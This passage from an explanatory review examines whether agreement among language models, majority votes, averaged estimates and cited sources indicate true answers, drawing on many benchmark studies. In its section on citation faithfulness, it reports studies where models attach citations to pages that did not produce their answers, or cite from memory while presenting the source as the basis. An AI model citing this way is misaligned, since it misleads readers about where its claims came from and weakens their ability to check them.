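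MMLU-Pro has the highest floor because its questions offer ten fixed options. A model that doesn't know the answer still has to choose one of them, and if one wrong option is tempting, several models will choose it. There may also be more than one tempting option. The formula above allows for only one, and it predicted a floor of 41% on MMLU-Pro. Liu therefore replaced sᴹ with the sum s₁ᴹ + s₂ᴹ + …, which has a term for each popular wrong answer, and this version produced the predictions in the table.

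The predictions are close, but Liu measured the formula's inputs on the same questions used to test the predictions. The match shows that the formula describes these panels well, but it doesn't show that anyone could estimate the floor without an answer key. Liu suggests that a few hundred questions with known answers are enough to measure the inputs for a new subject.

Liu also examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models agreed on an answer that counted as wrong. Two of the answers were right but in a different format from the key. In another case, the models gave an enthalpy per mole where the key had it per gram. Others were plainer mistakes. For example, the models all set up a problem about a particle accelerator in the same way and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

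These written-out answers suggest that the models weren't choosing among GPQA's usual four options, although Liu reports marking the test by letter. That might explain the low scores, since even the much smaller DeepSeek-8B averaged 62.8% on GPQA Diamond in Fu and colleagues' tests. The MMLU-Pro results are also puzzling, because for 51% of the questions, none of Qwen's 12 candidate answers matched the key. If the marking rejected some right answers there too, the true floor is lower than 14%.

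### More right answers, but a weaker warning

A panel of different models can give more right answers than one model, but its agreement can still be a worse guide to which answers to trust. In the AIME 2024 comparison with equally accurate voters, agreement among different models had an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower than agreement among samples of one model (self-consistency). Liu calls self-consistency better calibrated but less accurate, although AUROC measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, not calibration.

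A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose four samples of one model agree on five questions out of ten and are right each time. They split on the other five, and the winning answer is always wrong. The vote is right 50% of the time, and agreement separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, giving an AUROC of 1. Now suppose a panel of four models does the same, except that the right answer narrowly wins on two of the split questions. Accuracy rises to 70%, but the AUROC falls to 0.86 because a split vote no longer always means a wrong answer.

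Hamidieh and colleagues found that other models improved the sorting, but they used those models only to check one model's answers, so a narrow vote among the models couldn't replace a wrong answer with a right one.

A clear warning may be more useful than a few extra right answers to someone who can leave doubtful questions to an expert, but the panel's extra right answers matter more to someone who must answer every question.

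### Learning when to trust a minority

A majority vote counts every model equally, even if one is much more accurate on the subject than the others. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a separate program to choose among the answers of three small open-weight models. Its inputs include how similar each answer is to the others, a score for the quality of the reasoning, the model's stated confidence and the model's past accuracy on the same kind of question. The program uses about 3,200 questions with known answers to learn which combinations of inputs tend to accompany a right answer. It can then choose an answer that only one model gave.

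On 800 test questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, the best version of the trained program was right 60.3% of the time. The best single model for each subject was right 55.6% of the time, and a majority vote among the models was right 52.2% of the time. On a group of questions about misconceptions, the majority chose a plausible falsehood 36.4% of the time, and the trained program did so 26.1% of the time.

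Agreement was still the most useful input. In a simpler version of the program, leaving out the measures of similarity between answers lowered performance by 5.1 points, while leaving out both confidence and the information about each model lowered it by 3.8. Kallem's examples of a minority that deserved trust are less convincing, because in two of them the supposed minority is two models in a panel of three.

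The program also needs an answer key, and doing without one is the main attraction of a vote. What the program learns from test questions may not hold for other kinds of question, and it has to be retrained whenever one of the models is replaced. A simpler correction may not be enough. When Liu weighted each vote by the model's measured accuracy, the results were about the same as with a plain count.

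### Averaging numerical estimates

When the answer is a quantity, the average of several models' answers can be more accurate than any one of them, even if no two models agree. If one model estimates a crowd at 800 people and another at 1,200, and the true figure is 1,000, their average is exactly right.

Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation problems. For each problem, they collected 30 estimates from each model and a mixed set of 30, with ten from each. On all eight problems, the average of the mixed set had a smaller error than the typical error of a single estimate in the set. The largest reduction was on the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, where the error fell from 109.5% to 72.1%.

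By this measure, however, the error of an average is never greater than the average error of the estimates. The two are equal when every estimate is wrong in the same direction, as when averaging Claude's 30 estimates of a retailer's share price left the error at 22.6%. Averaging helps only to the extent that some estimates are too high and others too low, which gives different models an advantage. On the subway problem, Claude's estimates were typically too low and those of the other two models too high. Mixing them therefore removed 37 points of error, while averaging one model's estimates removed between 1 and 18.

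Even so, Claude's own average was off by 40.7% on that problem, much less than the mixed average. The mixed average was the most accurate of the four on three of the eight problems. Its mean error over all eight was the lowest, at 22%, against 29% for GPT-5, 32% for Claude and 61% for Gemini. Much of that lead comes from the subway problem, and on the other seven Gemini had the lowest mean error.

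In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when three models estimated people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products from 300 images. They took the median of one estimate from each model, which limits the effect of a wild guess. On average, the median was closer to the truth than 68% of individual estimates. Drawing more samples from the same model added cost but little accuracy. Single models sometimes had a lower error than the median, but none was best on every task.

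## The case that agreement shows consensus and not truth

Panels of models have gained most in contest mathematics, where models that go wrong tend to reach different wrong answers. That isn't true of many questions people ask a chatbot. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) argues that when there is no convenient way to check an answer, polling models shows what models tend to say rather than what is true. Models trained on similar text with similar goals have the same blind spots, it says, so extra votes mostly repeat the same mistakes. A later version for the machine learning conference ICML, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, has a milder summary for general readers, which warns against treating agreement as proof but allows that agreement may help to flag questions that need more checking.

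### The argument from unanimity

Suppose nine models all answer "yes" to two questions, and the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. A rule that uses only the models' answers has the same input for both questions, so it must give the same verdict on both and be wrong on one. Giving some models more weight, or adding models that also answer "yes" to both, doesn't change this.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues extend this to models' own reports, such as their confidence or how they expect other models to answer. They conclude that when errors are correlated, no rule that uses only these signals can reliably make answers more truthful. That would take an external verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones, such as a program that runs the code or a person who looks up the fact.

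By this argument, agreement can't make an answer certain, but it can still be statistical evidence that the answer is true. Kohli's nine judges agreed on 319 labels, of which about 29 were wrong. No rule based only on the labels could have identified the wrong ones, but someone who accepted all 319 would have been right 91% of the time.

The argument does show that counting votes can't raise that 91%. The figure also can't be determined from the votes. In Liu's tests, it ranged from 70% on MMLU-Pro to 100% on the AIME contests.

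### An experiment with yes-or-no questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested five open-weight models from 2025: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. They drew 25 answers to each question from each model, at each of two temperatures. All the questions had two possible answers:

- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 from Com2Sense, which asks whether a described situation makes sense
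- 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts
- 100 from Predict-the-Future, about events after the models' training data ended

The researchers also asked the models how confident they were and what percentage of language models would answer "yes". They then combined the answers in five ways and compared the accuracy of each with that of a single answer. The table averages their results across the models at the higher temperature. The Com2Sense figures leave out Gemma.

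| Method | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Humanity's Last Exam | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72% | 64% | 20% | 51% |
| Majority vote | 74% | 46% | 19% | 50% |
| Most confident answer | 72% | 48% | 16% | 52% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 74% | 46% | 16% | 51% |
| Votes weighted by predicted popularity | 72% | 44% | 19% | 49% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | 74% | 50% | 19% | 50% |

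No method was reliably better than a single answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* reports that polling several models usually doesn't help either.

How much this counts against voting depends on the test. On Predict-the-Future, single answers were right about half the time, no better than chance, so voting would not be expected to help. On BoolQ, a fairer test, majority voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 74.0% to 79.9%, while three of the other models hardly changed. But with only 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

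The large loss on Com2Sense seems more likely to be a scoring error than a real effect of voting. GPT-OSS-120B's single answers were right 65% of the time, but its majority answer was right on only 41% of the questions. Even if every correct majority was unanimous, the right answer must have averaged about 40% of the votes on the questions it lost. With votes that close, the winning answer should often change in a new sample, but it changed in only 1.5% of the Com2Sense cases between the two temperatures.

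The prompts also limited how much voting could help, because they told the models to answer with just "yes" or "no", whereas Wang and colleagues got most of their improvement by varying the written reasoning. Some of the five models may reason before answering anyway. Even so, the winning answer changed with temperature in only 2.9% of cases across all four tests, which suggests the 25 answers were often much the same.

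Asking a panel of models for probabilities may give more information than asking for yes-or-no answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected probability estimates from 15 models on 254 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of future events. Programs trained to combine the estimates benefited from the differences between models. The models were still much less accurate than the market, even when Douven used the market's price from the date each model's training data ended.

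### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) designed the last method in the table for questions that most people get wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, they ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then pick the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes" because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues put numbers to the example:

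1. 80% of people answer "yes", and they expect 95% of people to do the same.
2. The other 20% know that the answer is "no", and they expect 80% of people to answer "yes".
3. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%.
4. Only 80% actually answer "yes". "No" gets 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so the rule picks "no".

This depends on an informed minority that foresees the majority's mistake. If the people who knew the answer assumed that everyone else knew it too, they would predict no "yes" votes. The average prediction would drop to 76%, below the actual 80%, and the rule would wrongly pick "yes". If nobody knew the answer, everyone would vote "yes", and "no" could not get more votes than predicted.

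Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence aren't enough to identify the correct answer, even when voters are perfectly rational. They construct two questions that produce the same votes and confidence but have different correct answers. The voters know how common "yes" votes would be if "yes" were correct and if it were incorrect, but they don't know which is the case.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
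|---|---|---|
| "Yes" votes if "yes" is true | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if "no" is true | 67% | 17% |
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Each voter's prediction lies between the figures in the first two rows, because the voter is unsure which row applies. The actual vote matches the figure in the row that does apply, so it falls below the average prediction when the answer is "no" and above it when the answer is "yes". A rule that uses more information can therefore distinguish two panels that another rule would treat as the same.

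When people answered 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues note that the rule can't make up for evidence that the respondents don't have.

### Why the rule failed with language models

With language models, the surprisingly popular answer was about as accurate as the majority answer. One reason is that the rule can't overturn a unanimous vote, since no prediction can exceed 100%. If a model gives the same wrong answer 25 times, there is no minority answer for the rule to select. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found no stable group of informed dissenters among the models, and whether surprising popularity was a sign of a right or wrong answer varied between tests.

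The tests of single models also had a mismatch, because the prompt asked what percentage of language models would answer "yes" but all the votes came from one model. If that model answers "yes" every time and predicts that 85% of models will do so, "yes" counts as surprisingly popular. The rule would then follow the majority, which is roughly what happened.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the opposite of the rule's answer was right about 80% of the time. Single answers to these questions were right only 20% of the time, so reversing them would also have been right about 80% of the time. The finding therefore does not necessarily show that the predictions contain hidden knowledge. In an appendix, the researchers write that the rule produced "large gains" on this test and reduced accuracy on BoolQ, but their results show neither.

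The models predicted other models' answers much better than they judged whether their own were right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement to flag questions for a search or a human check. They also call agreement a warning sign, which is too strong as a general rule. Althoubi found that when a single model's answers agreed more, they were usually more likely to be right. On a test like BoolQ, most of the answers flagged for agreement would be correct.

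### Questions selected because models failed

The very low scores on Humanity's Last Exam are partly by design, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They tested each proposed question on several leading models and, for questions with an exact answer, accepted only those that every model got wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the models must all have given it. All 35 questions in the experiment are yes-or-no questions that passed this screening. Because they were selected for unanimous error, they can't show how often unanimous models are wrong in general.

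The result is still some evidence that models share errors. The five models in the experiment came out after the benchmark, so they weren't used to select its questions, but their single answers were wrong between 72% and 90% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the screening models' mistakes, selecting questions this way wouldn't have pushed their accuracy so far below one half.

Some of these "wrong" majorities may also have been right. The screening favours questions with faulty answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of questions, which would be about five in a set of 35. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from the exam and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

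*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 as originally written, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. On questions where the problem or the reference answer had been wrong, eight models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on average after the corrections. The checkers consulted models' answers, which might have favoured corrections that models agreed with, although human experts made the final decisions. None of these studies gives an error rate for the 35 yes-or-no questions, so it is unclear how many of the majorities were really wrong.

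### Agreement about random strings

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree even when a question has no right answer. They showed models strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Several pairs of models still made correlated choices, with correlations of up to 0.35. The pattern was similar at temperatures of zero and one, so adding randomness to the models' answers didn't remove it.

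This is good evidence that models can agree for reasons unrelated to truth. Agreement on a random string has a likelihood ratio of 1, because no true answer exists to make it more likely. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also attribute the correlation to biases built into the models rather than to shared knowledge. That may be correct for the random strings, but the result doesn't show how much these biases affect ordinary questions. A model with a slight bias toward option B can still choose C when it has learned that C is right. The bias should matter most when the model hasn't learned the answer. Error correlations measured on questions with known answers are a better guide to how often models make the same mistakes.

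### Gains in mathematics without a verifier

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues accept that extra samples help in mathematics and programming, and attribute this to external verifiers that can discard wrong answers. This explanation makes sense for pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k samples is right, because a user has to find the right sample to benefit from it.

A majority vote has no such check, yet Wang and colleagues found large gains in mathematics from counting final answers, as did Liu. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) also attributes the success of voting to mistakes being scattered across different answers. It reports a typical gain of 5% to 20% on a group of tests that includes StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions, so voting can help even when there are only two possible answers.

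Asking a model to verify answers can even work worse than choosing the most common one. When Qwen scored its own candidates in Liu's tests, its top choice was right less often than the self-consistency answer, by seven points on GPQA Diamond and three on OlympiadBench. Qwen was judging its own work, so these results aren't evidence against external checks such as running a program.

Scattered wrong answers explain the gains in mathematics better than verifiers do. The two explanations are easy to confuse because most contest problems have checkable answers and many possible wrong ones. Questions about names and dates could separate them, since a model can't work out an obscure birth year by reasoning but can get it wrong in many ways. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested only two-option questions, which have just one possible wrong answer each. They argue that open-ended tests usually bring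 in some hidden form of verification, but checking whether two models named the same year doesn't verify the year.

### Better weights without an answer key

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, are more optimistic about what a panel's answers can reveal. They also find that the surprisingly popular rule has no advantage over a majority vote for language models, but they give a different reason, which is that models are accurate enough to leave little systematic bias for the rule to correct.

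An alternative to a simple majority vote is to give more accurate models more weight. For a question with two options, the best weight for a model that is right with probability x is log(x/(1 − x)), assuming the models' answers are independent once the right answer is fixed. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the more accurate model outweighs five of the less accurate ones combined. If all the models or samples are equally accurate, as with repeated samples from one model, a simple majority vote is already the best method.

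Calculating these weights normally requires an answer key. Ai and colleagues instead estimate them from how often the models agree with each other across many questions. Their methods beat majority voting on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), on a set of judgments about which of two responses is better, and on data from a maternal health programme. This is evidence against the broad claim that patterns of agreement can't improve accuracy without a verifier.

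The methods assume that every model is at least as accurate as random guessing, and all five models were far below that on the Humanity's Last Exam questions. With two options, agreement can't show whether the assumption holds, because two independent models agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²) whether each is right 80% of the time or 20% of the time.

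## The case for relying on cited sources

When every model gives the same wrong answer, comparing the answers won't reveal the mistake, but a reader can often find it by opening a reliable source. This is the main argument for preferring sources to votes among models. Unlike a vote count, a citation points the reader to something outside the models, and the reader can ask who wrote it, when, and how the writer would know.

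The argument depends on someone opening the source. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people use Wikipedia to check biographies from PerplexityAI, an early product that combined a language model with web search. Of the sentences that Wikipedia supported, 36.0% had citations, and so did 37.6% of those it didn't support. The likelihood ratio is about 0.96, so the presence of a citation was no evidence that a sentence was right.

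### From a citation to a true claim

Suppose a model cites a web page for its answer that George Harrison of the Beatles was 25 when his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out. The citation establishes the claim only if several conditions all hold.

| What must hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The source exists | The model cites a biography that nobody wrote |
| The reader can open it | The page is behind a paywall |
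| It is on the subject | The page is about a different George Harrison |
| It supports this claim | The page gives the album's release date but not Harrison's date of birth |
| It is right | The page misprints the release year as 1969, so it supports the false answer 26 |
| Sources counted as separate are separate | The model cites three pages, but two of them copied their dates from the third |

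The last link matters only when a reader treats several sources as confirming each other.

A claim can be true even if a link in the chain is broken. Harrison was 25 whichever page the model cites, but a reader who can't open the page gains no reason to believe it from the citation. Small risks also add up. If each of the first five links holds 95% of the time when the earlier ones do, all five hold about 77% of the time.

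The later steps in checking a citation are harder. A program can test whether a link opens, and a reader can see whether the page is on the subject and supports the claim. Checking whether the page is right requires another source or knowledge of the subject, and pages that copy from each other rarely include an acknowledgment.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated three of these checks for research reports by 14 models. Their program opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages supported the claims much less often. The researchers call the last check "factual accuracy", although it compares the claim only with the page, which may be wrong.

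### What counts as support

The usual definition of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement s "attributable to identified sources" if the system provides passages P along with it, and a typical listener would agree that "According to P, s". In the Harrison example, which is also theirs, the passage supports the statement about his age even though the listener has to work it out from his date of birth and the album's release date.

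The statement has to make sense on its own. If a chatbot says "he was 25 years old", a checker must first expand this into a full sentence about Harrison and the album. Whether a source supports a statement can also depend on what the listener already knows. A passage that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, but only for someone who knows that those films make up the trilogy.

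Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source out of their definition of attribution. A false statement can therefore be fully attributable, because the definition requires only that the source support the statement.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turn this idea into two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their own citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Here is an invented answer with three sentences and five citations to four pages:

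| Sentence | Cited pages | Support |
|---|---|---|
| George Harrison was the Beatles' lead guitarist. | A and B | Each page supports the whole sentence |
| His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. | B and C | B names his first album and C gives its release date |
| He was 25 at the time. | D | D gives neither his age nor his date of birth |

The citations fully support two of the three sentences, so recall is 67%. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts toward precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does. Both citations in the second sentence therefore count. In total, four of the five citations count, so precision is 80%. If page B had also given the release date, it would have supported the second sentence by itself. The citation to C would not have counted, and precision would have been 60%.

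Each measure discourages a different shortcut. A model could raise its recall by citing every page on the internet for every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. Giving citations only for the easiest sentences could raise its precision but would lower its recall. Neither measure tests whether an answer is true. The third sentence in the example is true but lowers both scores, while an answer that repeated a page's mistakes could score 100% on both.

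### How models produce citations

Many systems cite sources as they write. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model marks which passage supports each sentence. Research agents repeat the search many times. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that plan the work, write search queries, explore the web and combine what they find into a report.

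Google's documentation for its Gemini models describes a similar process. The model decides whether a search would help, runs queries and writes an answer with links. In an example about the Euro 2024 football tournament, the sentence saying that Spain beat England links to one page, and the sentence saying that this was Spain's fourth title links to another. Each link is attached to a specific part of the answer but leads to a whole page, so the reader still has to find the relevant passage.

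Other systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, mostly using a small Llama model. Human checkers found that the sources supported every claim in 78% of answers when citations were added afterwards and 69% when they were written with the answer. Adding citations later may give better support because the system can search for passages that fit a finished sentence.

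A third approach points to exact passages. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for one such interface, explains how it works:

1. A developer supplies documents and turns citations on.
2. The interface splits the documents into sentences.
3. The model writes its answer and marks the sentences it is citing.
4. The interface copies out those sentences and gives their positions in the document.

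If the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", an answer about the grass comes with the first sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20. Software copies the cited text, so the model can't misquote it. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation guarantees that citations point to real places in the documents, but not that the cited passages support the claims. The current version also warns developers that some values may come back without a citation.

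### Why the cited page may not be where the answer came from

When Anthropic (2025) announced its citations feature, it wrote that citations refer to the exact passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". That is a claim about what caused the answer, and a citation can't prove it just by pointing to a real passage.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped cause the model to make it. If a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms this, the citation is correct, but the model may have known the answer from its training and then looked for a matching page. Citations that the system adds after the answer is finished can't have influenced it.

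Citations written along with the answer may also be unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* by planting words in passages. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its prompt.

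Planted words moved the citation in about 14% of cases on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues had found a rate of 57% in a similar test of a larger model, Command R+. The planted words do state part of the answer, so the models weren't always citing something irrelevant, but the results suggest that models sometimes choose citations by matching words. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined a model's internal workings and found that its citation decisions relied heavily on shallow cues, such as matching names.

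Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to make it cite sources more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. None cited more faithfully overall, and one was slightly worse. The test could detect a change of about seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced values in the passages, such as dates, with false ones and asked the questions again. A model that repeated the original value must have remembered it. The six small models they tested did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of claims, depending on the model. The rate also depended on how far they moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% for a change of two to five years and 16.3% for a change of more than a century, so some models may have read the false date and rejected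 it as implausible. The four largest models still attached citations to at least 89% of the claims they made from memory.

Abbas and colleagues argue that checking for support can't reveal this behaviour, because a model answering from memory chooses a page that agrees with its answer. The argument is sound for ordinary use, but their experiment doesn't test it well. The checking programs did no better than chance, but that may only show that they were weak. The researchers had removed the model's answer from every passage, so a good checker should have detected that the cited passage didn't support the claim.

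A correct citation is useful to a reader even if the model never relied on it, because the page still supports the claim. But it is weaker evidence if the model chose the page because it agreed with an answer the model already had. Suppose a relevant page states a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If someone picks one page at random and it states the claim, the likelihood ratio is 8. Now suppose a model searches ten such pages for one that states the claim. If the claim is true, the model will almost certainly find one. If the claim is false and the pages err independently, it will still find one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The ratio is only about 1.5, and a reader who sees just the cited page can't tell how the model chose it.

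### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims. In Min and colleagues' tests, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. Their method, FActScore, therefore splits a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each against a chosen source. The text's score is the fraction of its statements that the source supports. A model's overall score is the average over the questions it answers.

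The method treats every statement as equally important and assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. It also checks claims only against that source. For example, checkers marked a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported because his Wikipedia page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's page did.

SAFE, a 2024 method, checks statements against web search results instead of one fixed source. It first rewrites vague statements so that they make sense alone and drops irrelevant ones. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), it makes up to five rounds of Google searches for each statement, and a language model judges whether the results support the statement.

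Newer methods are designed to choose better claims or cost less. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. VeriFastScore, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, trains one small model to extract and check all the claims in roughly a single pass. FaStFact reads whole web pages rather than search snippets, but skips the search when the checking model is very confident. Skipping the search saves money, but the model then relies on its own memory, which removes the main advantage of using sources.

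A model can get a high share of claims right by saying very little. VeriScore addresses this by combining precision, P = S/T, with a form of recall, R = min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and K is the number of supported claims expected in a good answer. The final score, F1@K, is 2PR/(P + R). With K set to 20, an answer with nine supported claims out of ten has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.45, for a score of 0.60. An answer with 28 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.82. The longer answer scores higher even though it contains twelve unsupported claims and the shorter one contains one.

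The scores also depend heavily on choices unrelated to the answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training models to be more factual. Changing the evidence source, the value of K or the judging model affected the scores more than any training method did. Removing claims irrelevant to the question lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for methods that gave long answers. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing answers under identical settings.

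### How much search improves accuracy

Min and colleagues' test on biographies gives some evidence that search helps. ChatGPT, which had no search, scored 58.3%, while PerplexityAI, which did, scored 71.5%. These scores count irrelevant statements as failures, and PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant material from search results. Among relevant statements, about 35% of ChatGPT's were unsupported, compared with about 15% of PerplexityAI's. But these were different products, so search may not explain the whole difference. The test also favoured search, because the checkers used Wikipedia and PerplexityAI could have found the same pages. Even so, PerplexityAI's accuracy dropped sharply for less famous people.

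The same study includes a cleaner comparison, which used one model both with and without sources. ChatGPT estimated what share of the statements in each set of biographies was supported, first from memory and then with passages from Wikipedia.

| Biographies from | Human checkers | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
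| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT judged statements from memory, it accepted far too many, both from itself and from InstructGPT, another OpenAI model. Its estimates were within seven points of the human figures when it was given the passages. This is strong evidence that sources can correct a model's judgment when the right pages are available. However, the models date from 2022 and 2023, and a current model that remembers more facts might gain less from sources.

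Most of the more recent evidence concerns citations rather than truth. When Saxena and colleagues tested the small Llama model on FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, retrieval raised its score for citing the right sources from 27% to 77%. But better citations don't necessarily mean better answers. The method in *GenerationPrograms* (2025) greatly improved citations on two sets of questions but reduced the correctness of the answers by 2% and 7.1%. None of these studies makes the most useful comparison, which would give a current leading model the same questions with and without search and check its answers against a key.

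More searching may not help either. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the cited pages stayed relevant but supported a smaller share of the claims. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble keeping track of so much material.

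## When a model repeats the same wrong answer

A model's agreement with itself is less trustworthy the more of its errors it repeats every time. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how many errors models repeat this way.

### Agreement and accuracy in GPT-4.1

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The students sampled answers in sets of 50, each set for a single question from GPQA Diamond or AIME. For each set, Ding recorded the share that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was right.

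Higher agreement was only loosely associated with higher accuracy. Ding used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they put everything in the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. It was at least 0.31 on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number up to 999, and at most 0.38 on GPQA Diamond, which has only three wrong options per question.

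The table shows some of the GPQA results. Each entry is one set of 50 answers.

| Model | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself the most, but it was no more accurate than mini on the same questions. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval of 40% to 56%). This is partly because the questions were too hard for GPT-4.1, which was wrong on 52% of all entries. But agreement also added little information. Based on the table, GPT-4.1 was only about 1.2 times as likely to reach 80% agreement when its majority answer was right as when it was wrong.

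The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions, using known model versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did (89% against 82% on average), and both were right 48% of the time.

These models are old by late-2026 standards, but Ding also tried three newer Claude models on the same 48 questions, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. Opus 4.7's overall accuracy of 58% is surprisingly low, given that *HeavySkill* reports 81.5% on the full test for single responses from Claude 4.5. Some of the errors may be in the answer key. On one question, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D, but the key had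 B.

### Why the samples agree on a wrong answer

On a multiple-choice question, a model may keep choosing a letter partly because of its position. Ding tested this by shuffling the options of the 48 questions into two new random orders. A model that chose an option for its content should have kept choosing it wherever it appeared. Mini's majority answer kept the same content across the orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, whatever option was there.

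Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after the shuffle, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. These drops are less informative than the changes in content because their confidence intervals overlap. A tendency to avoid D also doesn't obviously explain the drops, since the right answer appeared equally often at each letter in the original order.

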